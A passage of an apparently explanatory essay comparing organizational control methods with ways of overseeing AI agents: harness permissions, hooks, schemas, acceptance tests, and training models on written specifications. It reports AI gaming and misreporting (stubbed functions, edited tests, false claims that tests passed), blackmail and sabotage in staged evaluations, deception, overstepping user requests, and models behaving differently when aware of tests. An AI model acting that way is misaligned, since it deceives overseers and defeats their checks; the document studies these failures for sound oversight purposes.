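| Kind | What triggers it | What it can block | What it cannot detect |
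|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | The agent tries to use a tool | A whole tool, or commands that match a pattern | Why the agent wants a permitted command, or everything a permitted program then does |
| Hooks | A fixed point in the agent's work, such as just before or after an action | The action, if the hook runs first | Anything the hook's author did not think to check |
| Fixed workflows | The previous step ends | Steps that are out of order or not in the program | Cases for which the programmer wrote no branch |
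| Typed tool interfaces | The agent calls a tool | Calls with missing or malformed values | Whether a well-formed value is true |
| Merge checks | Somebody proposes a change to the shared code | The merge | How the agent made the change, and faults that the checks do not test for |

Permission settings determine which actions the harness denies, which it asks the user about and which it allows. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an instruction file affects what the model tries to do, but not what the harness lets it do. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, a narrower rule that allows the agent to list files there has no effect.

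These rules match the text of a command, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask permission, and attribute user fatigue to the permission requests. A good sandbox can therefore spare people some of the requests they would otherwise stop reading.

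A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again. A hook that runs after an action can tidy up the code but cannot undo what the agent has done. Another kind runs when the agent is about to finish and can send it back to work, for instance until the tests pass. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code overrides such a hook after it has blocked eight times in a row without the agent using a tool. If a hook crashes, according to the same guide, the action usually goes ahead unless the developer has chosen otherwise. Because the work continues, a company can easily miss that a check is no longer running.

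In a fixed workflow, code chooses the next step and calls the model only where the task needs judgment, as *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) proposes. In the refund office, the code could look up the order and check the date, ask a model whether a photo shows damage, and then pay or refuse. The model could not forget the date check because the code would do it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this is the only way to guarantee that a workflow's rules are followed. *Compiled AI* (2026) goes further and has a model write the workflow once, as a program that then runs without a model. Either way, the customer with a gift and no receipt gets stuck unless the programmer has arranged for a person to take over, and the recalled heater goes back on the shelf every time unless the code checks a list of recalls.

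A typed tool interface defines the values that a call must contain. A refund tool might require an order number, an amount and a reason from a list. It would reject "about forty dollars" as an amount but accept $400 for a $40 kettle. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) requires three things besides the correct format: the agent's assignment is still active, it has authority for the action, and the action makes sense in the current situation. For a refund, this could mean that the agent still has the case, may pay out that much, and is not refunding the order a second time. Zhu has tried the design only in a prototype and small tests.

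Merge checks run on the server where a team keeps its shared code. The server blocks a change until certain tests have passed and, if the team wants, a person has approved it. A developer's private settings can stop her agent from receiving the shared instructions, but the merge checks still apply to whatever she and her agent submit.

### One rule, written two ways

Many projects tell agents to run the tests before committing (saving a set of changes to the project's history). If the rule is only a sentence in an instruction file, it depends on the agent, which may forget it late in a long session, run only one quick test, or run them all and then edit the code again. The commit looks the same whether or not the agent followed the rule, so colleagues who rely on it discover a lapse only when something breaks. A written instruction does leave room for judgment, since an agent that has corrected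 a spelling mistake in the manual can reasonably skip a 20-minute test run.

To turn an instruction to run the tests before committing into a check, a developer has to decide which command runs the tests and whether a test run still counts if the code is edited afterward. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for one project. The operating system blocks the commit unless the project's test command has finished successfully, and the agent receives a message explaining why. A developer could also write a hook that runs the tests at each commit, so they always cover the latest code.

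The check can refuse good work. If somebody else broke a test yesterday, the agent cannot commit its spelling correction today. Programmers also commonly write a failing test before the code to pass it, but the check prevents them from committing the test first. Unreliable tests make this worse. If a project has 1,000 tests and each fails for no reason once in 10,000 runs, the check will refuse about 10 percent of good commits. A refused commit is hard to overlook, though, unlike a forgotten instruction.

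The check can also run at the wrong point. Suppose an agent commits 12 times during a task and the full tests take 20 minutes, so testing every commit takes four hours. If one commit in ten breaks something, and finding the fault immediately instead of at the merge saves 30 minutes, each test run takes 20 minutes and saves an average of three. The team should run the full tests once, before the merge. It could still run a few quick tests at each commit, but if they catch only half the faults, they save an average of a minute and a half and should take less time than that.

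Neither version of the rule helps if the tests are wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports a trial in which a rules file required agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The file also required them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for keys. Three agents followed the task, but Codex added the keys, and its score on tests hidden from the agents fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Codex's own tests had passed, so a commit check that ran them would probably have accepted all 11 steps.

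### Enforced rules compared with stated ones

In recent trials, enforcement has generally reduced violations without preventing agents from finishing their work. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents with a written company policy in their instructions served simulated airline and retail customers. Some agents also had software that checked their actions against the policy. Enforcement improved compliance, and it preserved task success even when the agent had tried to break a rule. The checks took little time, since the software could make about 24,000 decisions a second.

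*NOMOS* (2026) automatically translates a written policy into checks. Among actions that changed something, such as a booking or an order, the rate of violations fell 26-fold for the airline and 4.5-fold for the retailer. Forty violations still got through at the retailer, 21 of which involved two rules that the translation had left out, one on where to send a refund and one on exchanging an item for the same item. The trial counted only violations of rules that the researchers could write as code themselves, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, so it cannot show how agents handled the vaguer parts of the policy.

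Enforcement also makes the choice of model matter less. *SOCpilot* (2026) gave models from two providers the same policy for responding to security incidents, and the models broke it at different rates. After software checked the models' plans, both rates fell close to zero, and the plans still covered the necessary tasks. Every violation involved an action that needed approval, which is easy for software to check, so the result may not extend to other rules.

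When rules are only stated, compliance can vary widely between models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports rates from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed one firmly worded rule, but its compliance fell to 34 percent when the prompt mentioned a low penalty and returned to 100 percent when the prompt described strong enforcement. In both cases, the enforcement was only described in text. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 commits by agents in real projects and found that compliance with instruction files was common but uneven.

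*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* was supposed to compare a rules file with enforcement by a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Agents behind the gate attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked them all. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service itself refused three. But the agents in those 45 runs had a neutral file instead of the rules file. Because of a script error, no agent with the rules file had access to the service without the gate, so the trial cannot show whether the file alone would have been enough.

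The evidence on fixed workflows is weaker. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) finds that they make costs easier to control and results easier to reproduce. Agents that plan their own work can tackle bugs spread over several files, but they need more coordination. Xian and colleagues argue similarly that, for medical agents, a fixed sequence is easier to debug and check for compliance, while a system that selects specialists for each case can adapt better.

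*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested agents on two versions of each task. They were generally more accurate on the version that left them less freedom, at little or no extra cost. The extra guidance was text that the agents could have disregarded, so the gain came from clearer directions rather than enforcement. Agents have improved considerably since 2025, so the gain in accuracy may well be smaller now, but a fixed workflow still has a more predictable cost.

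### Rules that software cannot check

Zheng and colleagues estimated how many written rules software could enforce. They took 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular projects and classified them by what software would have to examine to check each rule.

| What a check would examine | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or way of communicating | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
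| The contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single action | 29% | Never send changes straight to the main branch |
| Several actions and their order | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

Software can detect whether an agent follows the last three kinds of rules, but only 26 percent of those rules named every command and file needed for a check. The rest depended on knowledge of the project or the current task, so only about 22 percent of all the rules could become checks as written.

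Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent fill in the details, since it has already read the project. The operating system then enforces the resulting checks, and the agent cannot loosen any that were in force before it started. The agent thus does some of the work of Mintzberg's analysts. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, checks that agents wrote beforehand prevented 74 percent of the unsafe behavior that occurred without them.

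Software may be unable to judge some part of even an observable rule. If a rule requires an agent to update the manual whenever the program changes, a check can confirm that the agent edited the manual, but not that the new text is correct. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request and recommends strict enforcement where a rule has a concrete definition. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which simulated a society of agents, likewise favors blocking forbidden actions at the point where agents interact. It relies on the model's training and on monitoring for harms that depend on interpreting a permitted action.

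When software enforces a rule, a supervisor doesn't have to check whether the agent followed it, but somebody has to deal with the cases the software wrongly blocks. Suppose the refund software blocks any refund larger than the item's price. This prevents the $400 refund for the kettle, but it also blocks refunds that should include a delivery charge. If that happens six times a day and each case takes the supervisor 20 minutes, she spends 120 of her 400 minutes on these cases. The fix is to cap refunds at the total the customer paid, including delivery.

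## Specifications, output formats and tests as standards

An output standard specifies the result of a job and leaves the procedure to the worker. In the refund office, the accounts department pays customers from records that the clerks send, each of which must contain an order number, an amount and a reason. One clerk looks up the order on her computer and another phones the warehouse, but accounts can ignore the difference because their records have the same format. If the office replaced a clerk with an AI agent, accounts would not have to change anything, provided the agent's records were as good as the clerk's.

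### Specifying a result and measuring performance

Output standards include two different practices, and Mintzberg's pottery uses both. One is to require every lump of clay to weigh four pounds, so the thrower knows in advance what he will receive. The other is to set a division a profit target for the quarter, and nobody knows until the quarter ends whether the division has met it.

Suppose the pottery judged the wedger only by the average weight of the lumps she made in a month. She could meet a four-pound target by making half of them three pounds and half five, and the thrower could use none of them. The average is useful for control, because it helps a manager decide whether to keep the wedger, but the thrower can't use it to plan a pot.

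The same applies to agents. If a company knows that an agent handles 90 percent of refund requests correctly, it can decide whether the agent is worth using, but the accounts department still can't tell whether a particular record is one of the 10 percent the agent got wrong.

### Ouchi's two conditions

A manager can watch what people do or measure what they produce. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that the choice depends on whether the manager knows which steps lead to the right result and whether she can measure that result.

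| | Result can be measured | Result is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Process well understood** | Watch the work or measure the result (Apollo moon program) | Watch the work (tin can plant) |
| **Process poorly understood** | Measure the result (women's boutique) | Neither works, so select people for their skills and values (research laboratory) |

If the workers and machines in a tin can plant go through the right steps, the cans will be good, so nobody has to inspect them, although inspecting them would be easy. A boutique can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but it can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin, stock turnover and markdowns. A research laboratory can't write rules for making discoveries, and it can't measure their value in time either, because people may take up to fifty years to appreciate a discovery.

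The Apollo program could use either method, and Ouchi thought it would choose the cheaper. Since one failed mission would cost far too much, hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. Ouchi was describing the flight, whereas Mintzberg used the program's development as an example of work that nobody could specify at the outset. An organization can therefore apparently move from one cell of the table to another as it learns. The example also suggests that output standards work best when somebody can reject a bad result before it does harm.

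Measuring results reduces supervision less than one might expect. Ouchi describes a parts company where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year, while some 1,400 people ran the warehouse. The buyers compared bids and did not need to study how suppliers made the parts, and Ouchi attributes much of the purchasing department's small size to the efficiency of prices. But moving boxes also takes more people than ordering them, and purchasing had more managers relative to its staff, with one for about every six buyers compared with one for about every eight warehouse workers. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that personal surveillance and output measurement did not substitute for each other.

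People who use AI agents often have less choice than Ouchi's managers between watching the work and judging its results. They can't read as fast as an agent writes, so they end up judging the results, even when those are hard to judge.

### Templates and output schemas

The loosest output standard for an agent is a template, such as a bug report with headings for what happened and how to reproduce it. A person can use a report that is missing a heading, but a program often can't, so developers who pass an agent's output to other software tend to use output schemas.

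Suppose the refund record has a field called "decision", which must contain "pay", "refuse" or "refer". The harness can check the finished record and have the agent try again if the field contains anything else. Alternatively, the software that runs the model can use constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing an invalid value.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds some work before the pick. A separate program looks at the record so far and finds the tokens that could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

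p′(t) = p(t) / A

Here p(t) is the model's original probability for a permitted token t, and A is the total probability of all permitted tokens. The software picks a token, adds it to the record and repeats until the record is complete.

In this invented example, the model has reached the "decision" field, and each possible value is a single token.

| Next token | Original probability | Permitted? | New probability |
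|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 50% | No | 0% |
| pay | 30% | Yes | 60% |
| refuse | 15% | Yes | 30% |
| refer | 5% | Yes | 10% |

The constraint removes "approve", which the accounts software would not recognize. But "approve" meant the same as "pay", so removing it lowers the chance of paying from 80 to 60 percent and raises the chance of a refusal from 20 to 40 percent. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, some customers will lose refunds because the constraint excluded a synonym. Developers can reduce the problem by listing the permitted values in the prompt, which makes the model less likely to favor other words.

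Omitting a necessary option from the schema causes a worse problem. Suppose the schema permits only "pay" and "refuse", but the model assigns a probability of 90 percent to "unclear", 6 percent to "pay" and 4 percent to "refuse". When the probabilities of the two permitted options are rescaled to total 100 percent, "pay" has a 60 percent chance of being chosen. The accounts department receives a valid record that doesn't show the model's uncertainty, because the schema gave the agent no way to refer the case.

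A record can also satisfy its schema and be false. The office might add a true-or-false field for whether the clerk has checked the list of recalled products. An agent that never opened the list can write "true", and the record passes. It would be safer for the harness to fill in this field from its own log of what the agent opened.

Researchers disagree about whether strict formats make answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that strict formats lowered scores on reasoning problems, though they sometimes helped with classification. In one test, a model always put its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (Geng et al., 2025) found that constrained decoding, which enforces a format as the model writes, improved results by up to 4 percent. Both studies used models much weaker than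 today's, so the effect on current models could be quite different. Developers can avoid the ordering problem by letting the model reason freely first and then put its answer in the required format.

### Acceptance tests

A customer runs an acceptance test before accepting work. For software, the test is usually another program that gives the product some inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Unlike a schema, it can catch a well-formed but wrong answer, at least for the inputs it tries. A team can also enforce its tests through merge checks.

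The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is probably the best-known case of one person using tests to oversee a very large job. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had affected Bun. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, while the agents used about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the port.

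On Linux, Bun's test suite consisted of 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks. The developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the tests did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in, and the team could use them unchanged on the new version. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor, because the tests could act as a conformance suite, which checks that different versions of a program behave alike.

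The tests came in fairly late, however. Sumner first spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each change, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. When the agents had translated everything, none of it worked, and they worked through about 16,000 compiler errors before they could start on the tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked for himself that the tests were really running and then merged the code.

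The change added just over a million lines. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied on the tests and the reviewing agents for the rest. The agents took their next tasks from the list of failures, and he used it to track their progress.

He still spent most of the 11 days supervising. He read the agents' output for signs of trouble. When he found some, he had Claude change the agents' shared instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when agents began undoing one another's work, he had Claude add a ban on the commands responsible. The tests saved him much of the reading, but he still had to work out why the agents were going wrong.

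The tests also missed some regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Sumner lists 19 known regressions. In one, a placeholder value left over from the translation cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The same tests had also missed faults in the old version, 128 of which the new one fixes. All 19 regressions now have fixes, and the new version is in daily use, including in Willison's copy of Claude Code, where he found it in July.

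Few jobs suit this method as well as the Bun port did. The tests already existed, and the agents could check the old program's behavior for anything the tests didn't cover. A team building something new starts with neither. Even at ten minutes each, writing 60,624 tests would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's full-time work.

### Work aimed at the measure

The main objection to output standards is that people may aim at the measure instead of its purpose. In the 1950s, the sociologist Peter Blau described a public employment office that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they held more interviews and paid less attention to finding people jobs. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank agreed in 2016 to pay $185 million in penalties. Ouchi expected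 this problem wherever nobody can measure performance reliably, and warned that the measures would reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

Agents do something similar. During the Bun port, some agents that were supposed to get the code to compile replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors but also whatever the functions were meant to do. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The tests would probably have exposed most of the empty functions later. But an agent can also pass tests without writing working code, either by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers or by changing the tests themselves, so it matters that Sumner's agents neither skipped nor deleted any tests.

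The problem persists in newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, so it does not show how often the behavior occurs. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another.

Tests can mislead even if no agent ever cheats. Suppose an agent keeps making fresh attempts at a task until one passes. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes anyway, and assume that correct attempts always pass. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

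(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f)

Suppose the tests accept every correct attempt and 10 percent of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, about 9 percent of the accepted work is wrong. On a harder task where only 5 percent of attempts are correct, about 66 percent of the accepted work is wrong, although the tests are just as strict. A supervisor who learned to trust the tests on easy tasks could be badly misled on a hard one. To get back to 9 percent, she would need tests that accept only about one wrong attempt in 190.

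She can get closer to that by adding tests, hiding some of them from the agent, and preventing it from editing any. She can also generate inputs automatically, so the agent has no fixed list of answers to aim at. Since the port, Bun's developers have done this continuously for the parts of the program that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

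### Results that need a person's judgment

For some work, nobody knows how to write an adequate test. The research group Epoch AI had this problem when it tried out AI models on its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another.

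*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first results, from October. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the items on the grading lists. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results that included newer models. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the employee standard on any task.

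Epoch wrote its standards down as lists of items, but it still needed people to apply them. In the October round, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but produced a cluttered one. That chart might well have passed a schema requiring a title, labeled axes and a source. A grading list can include clarity, but only someone who can recognize a clear chart can grade that item. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, an error that no check of the report's format would have caught.

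An earlier trial at Epoch AI used an even less formal standard. The researcher Anson Ho counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result.

A higher score does not necessarily mean much less supervision. If a model met 80 percent of the items instead of 65, the reviewer would have 20 faults to fix in every 100 items instead of 35. But she wouldn't know in advance which items were faulty, so she would still have to check them all. She saves a lot of time only when a model is so reliable that she can stop checking most of its work. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For the rest of its work, Epoch, much like Ouchi's research laboratory, depends on hiring people who already know what good work looks like.

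## Standardized skills and norms in professions and trained models

Like Epoch AI, hospitals, universities and accounting firms depend on people who already know what good work looks like when they arrive. Mintzberg calls such an organization a professional bureaucracy. As in any bureaucracy, standards determine much of the work in advance, but here the workers bring those standards from their training. He expects this arrangement where the work is complex but stable, so that the skills are hard to learn but don't soon go out of date. A company that uses AI agents also relies on training that took place elsewhere. If that training standardized agents' skills and norms as medical education does for doctors, the company could give agents work that no instruction file covers and still know roughly what they would do.

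### Professions with few managers

In Mintzberg's account, a professional first decides which familiar category a case belongs to, then applies the response she was trained to use for it. He calls this pigeonholing. For example, a professor gives a lecture to 100 students but runs a seminar for 20. Colleagues who learned the same categories and responses can predict one another. In the nearly silent open-heart operation, the surgeon and the anesthetist could both see from the equipment which stage they had reached. A surgeon quoted by Mintzberg kept his notes for a complex operation on a single sheet, as 30 to 40 symbols that he could review in a minute or two the day before. He also thought a surgeon needed at least five years of training, and the sheet would presumably be useless without it.

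Coordination by standardized skills takes very few managers. When Mintzberg was writing, his faculty at McGill had 60 professors and one manager, the dean. But professionals get close supervision early in their careers. Interns and trainee accountants spend years working under qualified people before they may practice alone. Much of their supervision therefore happens before an employer has to rely on them.

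Professional associations, rather than employers, write the standards. They decide what a doctor should know and make sure that universities teach it. In one case Mintzberg describes, a hospital declined to adopt a new treatment, and an association of specialists resolved that failing to use it amounted to malpractice.

### Forest rangers and clans

Norms influence what people choose to do with their skills. The best-known study of norms in a scattered organization is *The Forest Ranger* (1960), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. Each ranger in the US Forest Service ran a district far from his superiors, among ranchers and loggers who wanted favors. Kaufman studied five of the roughly 800 districts and found that the rangers followed the agency's policies closely. The Service recruited mainly forestry graduates, trained them further, and moved them often, so that they became attached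 to the Service rather than to their neighbors.

The rangers also had a thick manual, kept diaries of how they spent each day, filed reports and received regular inspections. Because all of these controls applied to the same five men at once, Kaufman could not tell how much each control contributed. The norms may mainly have made inspection easier, since a ranger who agreed with a policy gave the inspector little to correct.

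Ouchi recommended a "clan", a group whose members share values and traditions, for work like the research laboratory's, which a manager can neither specify nor measure. A clan needs less explicit information than a system of rules or prices, but far more agreement among its members. Newcomers take a long time to absorb its unwritten traditions, so a clan copes badly with high turnover. An organization can avoid some of this learning by recruiting people who already share its values, but it has to pay to find them.

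This cost largely disappears with a model, because the developer trains it once and every copy starts work with the same dispositions.

### What colleagues overlook

Mintzberg likes professional bureaucracies but says bluntly that outsiders can't judge the work and insiders are reluctant to discipline one another. He cites a survey of academic medical centers in which 41 percent of physicians claimed to be responsible to no one. In a 2009 survey of 1,891 US physicians, Catherine DesRoches and colleagues found that 17 percent had direct knowledge of a colleague who was unfit to practice, and a third of those had not reported the colleague.

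Practitioners with the same license also differ a great deal in skill. In 2013, John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. The complication rate was 14.5 percent for the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2 percent for the highest-rated quarter. The sample was small, and skill may not explain the whole gap. Still, the raters could pick out the weaker surgeons from a single video, so the profession was evidently able to detect the problem but didn't routinely check for it.

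Administrators who try to correct such problems from outside tend to check whatever is easy to check. School principals in Montreal told Mintzberg that district supervisors telephoned them at 4:59 on Friday afternoons to make sure they hadn't left early. Professionals resist this kind of control, partly to protect their independence and partly because it ignores what matters in their work. Some hospitals have nevertheless used outside standards alongside professional training. *Hybrid management, organizational configuration, and medical professionalism* describes a clinical directorate in Portugal that combined standardized skills with output standards, more written procedures and close monitoring of performance.

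Pigeonholing also lets exceptions go unnoticed. A psychiatrist who believes that everyone needs psychoanalysis will find that each new patient fits the category. Like the refund clerk with the recalled heater, he has a response ready and sees no reason to ask anyone.

### Training a model toward a written character

Some AI developers now publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts between instructions, and behave safely. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly favors good judgment over clear rules. It concedes that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases. Microsoft has also drafted a code for its models. These documents mostly standardize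 norms, while a model's skills, such as programming, come largely from other parts of its training.

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later training stages. The model next trains on documents, written by other models, that discuss the constitution or tell stories about AIs that behave well. These are partly meant to offset the science fiction in the original collection, which may have taught the model that AIs turn on people. The model then trains on example conversations. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens behavior that scores well.

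For one set of conversations, Claude invented a user with an ethical dilemma, drafted advice, and then rewrote the advice with the relevant section of the constitution in its context window. Models trained on the rewritten advice took a harmful action in about 1 percent of test runs, compared with 19 percent for models trained on the first drafts.

In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 worked as an agent in a fictional organization and had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of extra training.

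| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful action taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for the choice | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations are the most interesting case because they differ so much from the test. The user faces the dilemma and the model only talks, yet training on these conversations changed how the model acted as an agent. Training directly on scenarios like those in the test worked less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, which suggests that it had partly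 learned the test scenarios rather than a general norm.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* how examples alone can be ambiguous. They trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Medical students who watch the same operation can likewise draw different lessons from it, depending on what their teachers told them.

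Li and colleagues then tried the method on staged tests like Anthropic's. With both documents and example conversations, harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. With example conversations that included reasoning, but no documents, the rates were 48 and 14 percent.

They also compared explaining rules with adding further rules. One specification contained only five rules, another added the reasons for each rule, and a third, as long as the second, added more detailed rules instead. Both additions reduced harmful behavior, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety policy to justify harm. One model did this in 20 percent of cases with the five rules alone, 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the explanations. This gives some support to Anthropic's preference for judgment, although the models were small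 by current standards and the detailed rules also helped.

### Ordinary conduct

A refund office worries more about ordinary conduct than about blackmail. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) at OpenAI measured ordinary conduct with 596 short conversations, each of which tested a clause of the Model Spec. In one, the developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the model should do so even when the user asks for three.

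| Model | Conversations in which it complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI revised the Model Spec after training the older models, which explains some of the improvement. The conversations were also simple, and none tested an agent at work. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses and also received the highest score. It may be the most compliant model, but its score may also be higher because it interprets ambiguous clauses the same way when it answers and when it grades. Researchers compared the grading instructions with human judgments, which should limit this problem but does not rule it out.

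*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models against their developers' published specifications. The best average score on Anthropic's constitution was 84 percent, but the models are now old and the constitution has since changed.

People would not call a colleague predictable if she followed the profession's code in only 89 percent of simple cases. Many of the failures were probably minor, though, and Guo and Wolfe warn that the scores don't weight clauses by importance. A company would need to know how often an agent breaks the few norms that other people rely on, such as reporting honestly what it has done.

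A model can also know a code without accepting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. But models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less often, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

### Entry tests and licenses

A hospital doesn't let a doctor practice until somebody outside the hospital has examined her. The nearest equivalent for a model is the developer's testing before release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users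 had asked for without checking with them.

If a supervisor can't count on an agent to refer exceptions to her, as the refund clerks do, she has to watch all of its work, even if the agent means no harm.

OpenAI gave up a launch because of the test, but it had also trained the model, designed the test, graded it and decided what to do about the result. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations.

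Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not make it, because every developer has strong financial reasons to release its best model. A medical board has no such financial stake in the doctors it licenses, and it can stop a doctor from practicing for any employer in its state. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice among the legal requirements it must now consider. The California act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need a license to release a model.

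A model that fails its tests can also be revised and tested again. Jackson reports that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Medical students who retake an exam get new questions. If a developer adjusts a model until it passes the same tests, the model may learn only to pass those tests, as happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model may even recognize that it is being tested. Jackson describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. It carried out unauthorized attacks anyway, including on targets that it had stated were real. Testing still revealed the fault in that case, but a model would pass if it behaved well only when it suspected a test.

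### Second opinions

Outside experts have begun to examine models from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These assessors are more like hospital inspectors than colleagues, because they don't work alongside the model from day to day.

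A doctor can ask a colleague for a second opinion. Similarly, a company can very cheaply have one copy of a model check another's work. This check is less useful if the copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose an agent in the refund office overlooks 10 percent of recalled products, and a second agent, which would also overlook 10 percent, checks its work. The second agent catches this share of the first one's misses:

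(1 − m)(1 − r)

Here m is the share of recalled products that each agent misses when working alone, and r is the correlation between the agents' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

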